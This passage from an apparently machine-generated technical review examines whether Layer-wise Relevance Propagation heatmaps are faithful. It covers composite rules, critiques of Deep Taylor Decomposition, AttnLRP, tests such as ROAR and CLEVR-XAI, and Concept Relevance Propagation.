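Binder, Weber and colleagues later objected to the model randomization test, but most of their objections do not apply to these results. Skip connections and strong activations may explain why a heatmap changes little when the weights are randomized, but here all the weights keep their trained values. Their point about noise does apply. A noisy method gets a low SSIM between its heatmaps for two classes without explaining either class, so 0.4 is not better than 0.8, but noise cannot produce a value near 1.

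Similar evidence for the two classes cannot be the whole explanation for the convergence, because the random relevance vectors also converged and they do not represent any class. A defender could still argue that it is part of the explanation, since two classes may rely on the same pixels and certainly share the regions that the lower layers ignore.

### What the composite rule repaired

LRP's developers already knew that the positive-only rule had trouble distinguishing classes. In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues advised using few dense layers so that relevance would stay connected to the predicted concept. In October 2019, Kohlbrenner and colleagues wrote that LRP-αβ lacked class sensitivity, and they tested a remedy that practitioners had already adopted. Their paper predates the theorem, so it addresses the earlier complaints but not the proof.

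The remedy is a composite rule, which uses LRP-z or LRP-ε in the dense layers near the output, LRP-αβ in the convolutional layers, and often the flat rule at the input. The signed rule in the dense layers preserves differences between classes where the network separates them, and LRP-αβ limits noise across the many convolutional layers. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the composite heatmaps on VGG-16 highlighted different animals depending on the class, while the heatmaps from single rules hardly changed.

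Kohlbrenner and colleagues then compared the rules by their box-based localization score, on which a uniform heatmap gets 1.

| Rule | Pascal VOC, CaffeNet | ImageNet, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Composite, α = 2, flat rule at the input | 2.716 | 1.902 |
| Composite, α = 1, no flat rule | 2.664 | 1.704 |
| LRP-αβ throughout, α = 2 | 1.843 | 1.702 |
| Positive-only throughout | 1.486 | 1.609 |
| LRP-z throughout | 2.128 | 1.347 |

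The gain is large on Pascal VOC, where a good score often requires picking out one object among several. It is smaller on ImageNet, where the composite with α = 1 does no better than using α = 2 in every layer. Without the weighting for box size, this composite puts 69.0% of the positive relevance inside the box, slightly less than the positive-only rule's 69.9%.

A heatmap that marks the object gets a high localization score even if the model relies on the background, as it did with the copyright tag on the horse photographs. Kohlbrenner and colleagues anticipated this problem and hid either the object or its surroundings. Hiding the object lowered the logit more, especially for small objects. This makes localization a reasonable measure on average, but it does not show what the model used in any single image. Sarpong and Commey describe mixed rules as empirically more faithful than any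 single rule, which is a stronger claim than localization scores can support.

Sixt and colleagues tested the composite rule and concluded that the underlying problem remained. On VGG-16, its heatmaps changed when they randomized the weights, but the fine structure looked the same except for its local brightness. Random relevance vectors stayed distinct through the dense layers and started to converge where the rule switched to LRP-αβ. On ResNet-50, the composite heatmaps still converged globally, because the network has only one dense layer and the averaging step before it sends the same gradient to every location. The last convolutional layers also work on a 7 × 7 grid, where a few 3 × 3 kernels are enough to mix the whole image.

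Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, describe the influence that later layers still have on the explanation as a coarse grid. If the convolutional part ends in an 8 × 8 map, the dense layers can brighten or darken 64 areas of an otherwise fixed picture. This can move the emphasis from a dog to a cat beside it, but it can't show which details of the cat's face favoured one breed over another if both breeds depend on the same area.

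### The theory behind the positive-only rule

The positive-only rule also had a theoretical defence. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, acknowledged that the choice of propagation rules had been mainly heuristic and tried to derive the rules from Taylor expansions. The idea is to compare an image $x$ with a root point $\tilde{x}$, a similar image for which the output is zero:

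$$f(x) \approx \sum_p \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\right|_{\tilde{x}} (x_p - \tilde{x}_p)$$

Each term is the relevance of one pixel. For a photograph of a building, a good root point would be the same photograph with the building blurred out. Such points are hard to find for a whole network, so Deep Taylor Decomposition expands one neuron at a time. It starts at the neuron's input and moves along a direction $v$ until the neuron's output reaches zero. Input $i$ then receives

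$$R_i = \frac{w_i v_i}{\sum_{i'} w_{i'} v_{i'}}\, R_j$$

The direction $v$ determines the rule. Setting $v$ to the input where the weight is positive and to zero elsewhere gives the positive-only rule. Setting $v$ to the weights makes the shares proportional to the squared weights.

Montavon, Bach and colleagues also required that no pixel have negative relevance. They described this as assuming a model without contradictory evidence. The rules they derived therefore produce the non-negative matrices that the rank-1 theorem is about.

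Sixt and Landgraf examined what happens when the expansion continues through several layers. The relevance of a neuron depends on the activations below it, so the next expansion has to differentiate that relevance. With a single activation $a$, a slope $g$ and a root point $\tilde{a}(a)$, the relevance is $g\,(a - \tilde{a}(a))$, and its derivative is

$$g\,\bigl(1 - \tilde{a}'(a)\bigr)$$

If the root point stays constant when $a$ changes slightly, the derivative is $g$. Repeating this through the layers gives the chain rule, so the result is the gradient multiplied by $x - \tilde{x}$. With a root point of zero, this is gradient × input, the noisy method that Deep Taylor Decomposition was supposed to improve on.

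If the root point moves with $a$, the result depends on how fast it moves. A rate of 1 makes the derivative zero, and a rate of 2 reverses its sign. The theory barely restricts this rate, so Sixt and Landgraf concluded that a suitable choice of root points could justify any explanation.

They also found that the usual rules break an assumption of the theory. A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces, and the expansion is reliable only if the root point lies on the same piece as the input. In a random three-layer network with ten neurons per layer, only 38.7% of the root points for LRP-γ with γ = 1, a common rule, even had the same gradient as the input. In 13.85% of cases the root point had the same network output as the input, so it could not explain that output. This test on one small untrained network refutes a general guarantee, but it does not measure how large the error is in trained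 networks.

Given this critique, Deep Taylor Decomposition offers little reason to trust an LRP heatmap, so the rules need support from tests. A particular heatmap could still be correct. LRP's developers appear not to have published a reply. Their closest response was to the 2020 theorem, when the paper introducing the CLEVR-XAI benchmark suggested that convergence might dominate only in networks with very many layers. The result for the six-layer network counts against that. Authors still cite Deep Taylor Decomposition. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026), for example, describes it as the common way to derive LRP rules.

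### Newer rules and the return of negative relevance

Dropping negative contributions can also give two networks that compute the same function entirely different heatmaps, as *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) demonstrates on VGG-19. The paper adds two neurons to a layer without changing the network's output for any input. The positive-only rule then sends almost all relevance through the new positive neuron, to parts of the image disconnected from the output.

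Later rules keep at least some negative relevance. LRP-γ strengthens positive contributions without discarding the others:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij} + \gamma z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} \left(z_{i'j} + \gamma z_{i'j}^+\right)}\, R_j$$

LRP-γ is the same as LRP-z when γ = 0 and approaches the positive-only rule as γ grows. For a neuron with contributions of 3, 2 and −1 and a relevance of 4, γ = 1 gives relevances of about 2.67, 1.78 and −0.44. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) uses LRP-ε near the output, LRP-γ in the middle layers and a rule for bounded pixel values near the input. The rank-1 theorem does not cover LRP-γ at any finite γ, but a large γ makes the matrices almost non-negative, so how much information is kept depends on the γ the user chooses.

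Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, extended LRP to transformers, the architecture of large language models. Lapuschkin and Samek are the corresponding authors. The method uses LRP-ε in linear layers and adds LRP-γ only in vision transformers, because language models showed no visible noise. Transformers also contain softmax functions, which turn a list of scores $x_i$ into positive weights $s_i$ that add up to 1. For these, Achtibat and colleagues derived the rule

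$$R_i = x_i\Bigl(R'_i - s_i \sum_j R'_j\Bigr)$$

where $R'$ is the relevance arriving from above. The subtraction allows negative scores even when all the incoming relevance is positive. Achtibat and colleagues also criticise a rival method for attributing only positively and ignoring counteracting evidence, which is much the same complaint that critics had made about positive-only LRP.

The AttnLRP paper still presents the method as part of Deep Taylor Decomposition but assumes a constant reference point. This avoids the criticism that moving root points can justify anything, but it also means the theory reduces to the gradient. The paper acknowledges that expanding at the input is equivalent to gradient × input. AttnLRP differs from gradient × input mainly in how it treats the nonlinear parts. The convergence theorem for positive-only rules does not apply to AttnLRP's signed rules, but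 only measurements could rule out convergence, since LRP-αβ with α = 2 and β = 1 also converges despite using negative contributions.

### Two accounts from 2025

Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) returned to the matrix product in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* and proved limits on the size of LRP-αβ scores that do not depend on the size of the weights. If relevance starts at 1, for example, the positive-only scores in any layer add up to no more than 1. They suggest that these limits explain why LRP scores change so little when the upper layers are randomized. But a limit on the size of the scores does not determine which pixels receive them. The rank-1 theorem addresses that pattern, which stays the same when the scores are rescaled.

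*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) offers a different explanation that also covers Guided Backpropagation. A ReLU neuron is active only if its weights point roughly in the same direction as its input. If the weights of active neurons are multiplied by positive factors and added up, the sum therefore resembles the input. Negative factors would cancel much of the resemblance, but these methods filter them out. Zheng and colleagues proved that the heatmap approximates the input itself for a network with one large hidden layer and random weights that favour no direction. In trained networks the resemblance is weaker, and the background tends to disappear because it does not activate the upper layers.

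On this account, randomizing the upper weights changes little because random weights still produce the resemblance, but removing weights should destroy it. Zheng and colleagues set most of the upper weights of VGG-16 to zero, keeping, for example, only 0.25% of the inputs to a dense layer, and the heatmaps lost much of their content. They see this as evidence against the rank-1 explanation, which they read as implying that no change to the upper weights matters.

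That reading is too strict because the theorem excludes matrices with empty or orthogonal columns, and such columns are more likely after such drastic removal. Convergence in convolutional layers is also partly local, so a heatmap can change if relevance enters at only a few locations. The two explanations are compatible for the positive-only rule, but the alignment account also covers methods outside the theorem.

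Zheng and colleagues also tested the argument of Binder, Weber and colleagues that strong activations keep heatmaps stable. They propagated from only the strongest 10% of activations in a layer, then from only the weakest 10% of the nonzero ones. The two sets of heatmaps differed when propagation started in lower layers but not when it started in higher ones, so strong activations cannot be the decisive factor in the higher layers.

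They conclude that these heatmaps show which input information the model uses, not how important each pixel is. A heatmap could therefore help a user find out what the network has discarded, such as the leaves behind a bird, but not whether the remaining information counted for or against a particular class.

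## Tests of faithfulness and the move to explanations by concept

Randomizing a network's weights can show that a heatmap depends on them, but not that it marks the right pixels. For that, LRP's developers have relied mainly on the occlusion test. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended it from handwritten digits to photographs. Starting with the highest-scored region, they replaced 100 regions of 9 × 9 pixels, or 15.7% of the image, with random colours. Their measure is the average drop in the class score $f$ along the way:

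$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, $L$ is the number of replacements, and the angle brackets mark the average over all images. If a score falls from 10 to 7 and then to 5, the result is (0 + 3 + 5)/3, or about 2.7. A higher value means a better heatmap.

On 5,040 images from each of three photograph collections, LRP scored higher than gradient size, an older method called deconvolution, and a random order, meaning it was better at finding regions whose destruction hurts the prediction. The test uses only the order of the highest-ranked regions, so it provides little evidence about the size or sign of the scores.

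Samek and colleagues also did not test the positive-only rule that critics later attacked, so their results can't be used to defend it. They tested LRP-αβ with α = 2 and β = 1, and LRP-ε, which did slightly better. They left out gradient × input, which nearly coincides with LRP-ε in ReLU networks when ε is small. Part of LRP's lead over the gradient may therefore come from multiplying by the input. They counted the smaller file size of LRP heatmaps as an advantage, but a smooth picture unrelated to the network would compress well too.

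### Altered images and the retraining remedy

The main objection to occlusion is that a photograph with patches of random colour looks like nothing in the training data, so the score may fall because the image is strange rather than because the network lost important information. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of unaltered ImageNet test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. A network trained from scratch on images altered in this way still reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for the task remained.

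Samek and colleagues altered far less of each image, so the effect on their results was probably smaller, though one result may reflect it. With one network, trained on the MIT Places collection, the gradient at first did clearly better than a random order on images from that collection, but worse than random on images from another. They attributed this to the second collection being unlike the training data.

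Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It computes a heatmap for every training and test image, replaces the highest-scored 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour, and trains new networks on the altered images. If the heatmaps found the important pixels, the new networks should do badly. To show the benefit of retraining, Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 features, of which four were informative, and ranked the useless features first. Accuracy soon dropped without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 useless features were gone.

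On three image datasets, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better under ROAR than a random choice of pixels. Two methods that combine gradients from noisy copies of the image, VarGrad and a squared version of SmoothGrad, did much better. Hooker and colleagues did not test LRP, and they warned against generalizing the results for Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients to other methods.

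The drawback of retraining is that the tested network is no longer the one that the heatmap explains. For example, a faithful heatmap for the network that recognised horses by a copyright tag marks the tag. ROAR therefore removes the tag, and the new network learns to recognise horses by their shape. Accuracy hardly falls, so the heatmap scores poorly even though it was right about the first network. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged both the change of model and the problem of redundant information, which they tried to detect by removing pixels in several stages.

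*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that ROAR and a related test, ROAD, persistently favour blurry heatmaps. This could bias comparisons of LRP rules, since the flat rule is designed to make heatmaps coarser.

### CLEVR-XAI

Another way to avoid the problem is to leave the image and the network unchanged and choose a task in which the important region is known. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) does this with computer-generated scenes of three to ten geometric objects on a plain grey surface. A network receives a scene and a question, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The program that generates the question also records which object it is about, so the pixels of that object serve as the correct explanation.

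The benchmark has 10,000 images, 39,761 simple questions about one object, and 100,000 complex questions that may involve counting or comparing several objects. Arras and colleagues score a heatmap in two ways. Mass accuracy is the share of the total relevance that falls on the target object. If the object covers K pixels, rank accuracy is the fraction of the K highest-scored pixels that lie on it. The table shows the averages for simple questions that the network answered correctly.

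| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, best variant | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Positive-only rule in every layer | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| GradCAM | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The best variant of LRP used the positive-only rule in all hidden layers and a special rule for bounded pixel values at the input. Using LRP-ε in the last three layers gave equal or slightly worse results, and using it everywhere gave very poor ones. These results almost reverse those of the model randomization test, which GradCAM passed and Guided Backpropagation failed. Arras and colleagues suspected that randomization is too far removed from the actual prediction to allow a precise comparison.

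The scores make the methods look somewhat better than they are, because Arras and colleagues chose the best settings for each method on the benchmark itself. Settings matter a great deal. Integrated Gradients, for example, drops from 0.71 to 0.27 with the usual black baseline. For mass accuracy, the best results usually came from squaring the heatmap values, which favors heatmaps with a few strong peaks. Squaring also removes the sign, so the benchmark can't show whether a method separates evidence for an answer from evidence against it. The team also had a stake in the outcome. In *benchmarking neural network explanations*, an announcement by the Berlin research institute BIFOLD, Samek said he was "extremely happy" that LRP was among the best methods.

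Arras and colleagues used their results to answer the 2020 convergence theorem. They found that relevance fell on the right object, and did so more often when the network was more confident. They saw no sign that convergence harmed the heatmaps in their 12-layer network. They also argued that similar heatmaps for different classes are to be expected from an ordinary image classifier, because it detects much the same features whatever class the user asks about and separates the classes only at the end. A question, by contrast, changes what the hidden layers compute.

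### The attempt to reproduce it

In their benchmark, Arras and colleagues explained only the answer the network gave and never checked whether the heatmap would change for another answer. Sixt and Landgraf checked this on a network of the same type, which they trained to 93.47% accuracy, close to the original 93.3%. They applied the positive-only rule to 1,000 cases and compared the heatmap for the correct answer with one for a wrong answer of the same kind, such as "cube" instead of "sphere", and with one for a different question.

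A different question moved the relevance to other objects. A wrong answer left the heatmap visually unchanged.

The architecture explains both results. The convolutional layers reduce the image to a grid of 8 × 8 locations. The network then forms all 64 × 64 pairs of locations and attaches the question to each pair before the fully connected layers. The question therefore affects the activations in those layers, and locations that match it can make larger contributions, which the positive-only rule captures. The network chooses between "sphere" and "cube" only in the last layer, and the rule loses that information as it propagates relevance back to the image.

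The high scores are real, but they don't refute the theorem. The heatmap locates the object that the question is about but cannot show why the network gave one answer instead of another. The evidence for "sphere" and for "cube" lies on the same object, but the two explanations should at least differ in sign or in detail. Sixt and Landgraf point out that if someone altered the network to predict spheres instead of cubes, the explanation would not reflect the change.

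They ran this check only on the positive-only rule. The variant with LRP-ε in the last layers should respond more to the answer, but it scored no better on CLEVR-XAI. A developer who compares rules only by how well they locate objects therefore has no reason to choose the one that keeps information about the answer.

### Rule comparisons from 2026

The best rule also depends on the network. Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026), in *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, compared LRP rules on graph neural networks, which take a set of connected nodes as input. In their synthetic data, each node stands for a gene, and they chose which nodes carried the signal.

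When the signal was spread over a hub, a pathway or a cascade of nodes, LRP-ε and LRP-γ always ranked a signal node first and placed about 93–98% of the relevance on signal nodes. LRP-αβ and the positive-only rule ranked a signal node first in only 60–64% of cases and placed 55–67% of the relevance on signal nodes. When a single node carried the signal, every rule performed poorly, ranking that node first in about 27–33% of cases. The network was only about 80% accurate on this task, which may explain part of the failure. The absolute figures seem to depend on the set-up, because the paper's main comparison reports only 72% for LRP-ε on pathways.

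This reverses the ranking on CLEVR-XAI, where LRP-ε did poorly. Arras and colleagues had suspected that its weakness was specific to image networks, since it had worked well on text, and the graph results fit that suspicion. The graph results don't support using one default rule for all networks.

Real biological data rarely come with a correct explanation to compare against. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, used LRP on models that identify a cell's type from the activity of its genes. Relevance scores recovered known marker genes far better than ranking genes by activity did. For blood cell subtypes, the scores also recovered markers better when the model's prediction was correct. These results are encouraging, but a missing marker doesn't prove that the explanation is bad, because the model may have reached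 the right answer through other genes.

For a stricter test, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues simulated 128 genes with known regulatory links and included two control models. One had random weights throughout, and the other had a pretrained lower part and a random, untrained upper part. The second control is close to the condition that exposed the flaw in the positive-only rule in image networks. They warn that conclusions depend strongly on the choice of reference, baseline and control.

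### A negative score for a useful input

Fidelity to a model and information about the data can come apart even with two inputs. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, with Müller among them, divided an input into a signal, which is relevant to the task, and a distractor, which is not. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, summarise the idea. Suppose that

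$$x_1 = \text{signal} + \text{noise}, \qquad x_2 = \text{noise}, \qquad f(x) = x_1 - x_2$$

The model subtracts the noise and returns the signal exactly. With a signal of 2 and noise of 3, the inputs are 5 and 3, and the output is 2. LRP-z gives the inputs scores of 5 and −3.

The score of −3 correctly describes the model, which subtracts $x_2$. Setting $x_2$ to zero would raise the output from 2 to 5. In their overview of LRP, Samek and colleagues also define a feature's contribution to a linear model as weight times input, and they take a negative score to mean that the feature contradicts the decision.

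That reading is wrong as a statement about the data, because the second input contains only noise and so is no evidence for a small signal. It helps the model by cancelling the noise in the first input. If the noise rises from 3 to 4, the scores become 6 and −4, although neither the signal nor the output has changed. A user who wants to learn about the world and not the model would prefer scores of 2 and 0, which come from multiplying the weights by the signal alone. The weights and one input are not enough to calculate these scores. Calculating them also requires knowing how signal and noise vary across the data, which Kindermans and colleagues proposed to estimate.

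The positive-only rule also gives 2 and 0 here, but only by accident. If $x_1$ is votes for a proposal and $x_2$ is votes against it, with the same values and the same model, the −3 is real counter-evidence, but the rule still gives zero. It can't distinguish the two cases because it doesn't use the data.

Mamalakis and colleagues built a benchmark in which the sign of each pixel's relevance matters. A network decides whether circular or square frames cover more of an image. Relative to a blank image, every pixel in a square counts against the answer "circles". The positive-only rule cannot show this because it assigns no negative relevance, but that would not have lowered its score on CLEVR-XAI.

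### Why faithfulness tests disagree

The same two-input model shows how two reasonable tests can rank explanations differently. The first test removes each input in turn. Removing $x_1$ lowers the output by 5 and removing $x_2$ raises it by 3, which matches the LRP-z scores exactly. The second test makes a small change to an input and compares the effect on the output with the change multiplied by the input's score. Lowering $x_1$ by 1 lowers the output by 1. The gradient, with scores of 1 and −1, predicts this exactly, while the LRP-z scores predict a drop of 5.

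The second test is a case of "infidelity". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares this measure with two others, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which apply to a selection of important features. Sufficiency is the drop in predicted probability when only the selected features remain, and a small drop is good. Comprehensiveness is the drop when they are removed, and a large drop is good. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite order.

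Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can favour different words, as an invented film review illustrates. Suppose a model gives "excellent, not boring" a 95% probability of being positive. It also gives "excellent" alone 95%, but "not" alone only 40%, so sufficiency favours "excellent" as the explanation. Removing "excellent" leaves "not boring", which still gets 85%, while removing "not" leaves "excellent, boring", which gets 50%, so comprehensiveness favours "not". Neither result is wrong, because sufficiency tests whether a word is enough to produce the prediction, and comprehensiveness tests how much the prediction depends on that word.

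Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithfulness" leaves several choices open: which altered inputs to compare, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Anyone testing faithfulness has to justify these choices by how the explanation will be used. Their example is the notice that a US lender must send when it refuses credit, stating the principal reasons.

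Their formal framework covers only tests that leave the model unchanged, so it excludes ROAR. But the same point helps explain the conflict that Binder, Weber and colleagues found between occlusion and model randomization. Occlusion tests whether a heatmap marks the regions that the output depends on, while randomization tests whether the heatmap depends on the model's weights, so a heatmap can do well on one and badly on the other. This doesn't excuse every failure. If a developer claims that a heatmap shows why the network answered "sphere" rather than "cube", a high occlusion score doesn't support that claim when the heatmap is the same for both answers.

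### Concept Relevance Propagation

Even a perfect heatmap shows only where the evidence is. If a network that estimates age relies on the eyes in three portraits, all three heatmaps will mark the eyes, though the network may have responded to large irises in one and wrinkles in another. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) set out to recover this missing information in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*. Lapuschkin and Samek are the corresponding authors.

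Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) starts with an ordinary LRP pass from the chosen class down to some hidden layer. Each channel there, meaning a group of neurons that apply the same filter at different locations, now has a relevance score. The user picks a channel, or lets the software pick the most relevant ones. CRP then sets the relevance of all other channels in the layer to zero and continues down to the pixels. For LRP-z, the masked step is

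$$R_i = \sum_j \delta_j\, \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j$$

where $\delta_j$ is 1 for neurons in the chosen channel and 0 for the rest. The result is a heatmap for that channel alone. If three channels have relevances of 6, 3 and −1, keeping the second sends a total of 3 towards the pixels.

To find out what the channel stands for, CRP searches a dataset for the images in which the channel is most relevant to a prediction. The usual approach is to pick the images that activate the channel most strongly, but Achtibat and colleagues use relevance because a channel can be very active without affecting the output. They then crop or mask the images to the parts that the channel's heatmap marks, and a person looks for what the images have in common.

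In their main case, a network identifies a bird as a Northern Flicker. The ordinary heatmap highlights the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. CRP finds channels whose examples suggest "red spot" and "black eyes", but also two channels for dots on the bird's torso, and it ranks the dotted texture as the most relevant feature. It also shows that the "red spot" channel responded to a strip of red in the tail. A user with only the ordinary heatmap could easily have missed both the dotted plumage and the tail.

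Achtibat and colleagues report that CRP also had advantages over several conventional heatmap methods in a user study. This is evidence that people can use the explanations, but not that they are faithful. The ablation experiments bear more directly on faithfulness. In these, the researchers switch off the channels most relevant to a suspected artifact in the training images and check how the prediction changes, which tests a channel's importance without relying on a heatmap.

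CRP only partly answers the critics. For a given image, LRP's backward pass is linear in the relevance, so the heatmaps for all the channels in a layer add up to the ordinary LRP heatmap. CRP therefore sorts the relevance that LRP assigned without correcting it. The ranking of channels may hardly depend on the class if the layers above use the positive-only rule. If the layers below use it, the heatmaps for two channels can still differ in location, but their fine detail may become similar.

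CRP also assumes that each channel encodes one concept that people can recognise. Achtibat and colleagues base this assumption on earlier research, and they admit that names such as "red spot" reflect their subjective reading of the examples. That name would be misleading if the channel responded to both red feathers and red berries. Two channels may also encode the same concept, as in the Flicker case, where both seem to encode dots.

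SemanticLens (2025), a later method from the same group, automates part of this reading. It passes each unit's example images through a separate model trained on images and text. A user can then search for units by typing a word, or look for units whose examples don't belong together. This makes it practical to inspect thousands of units, but the labels also depend on what the second model recognises.
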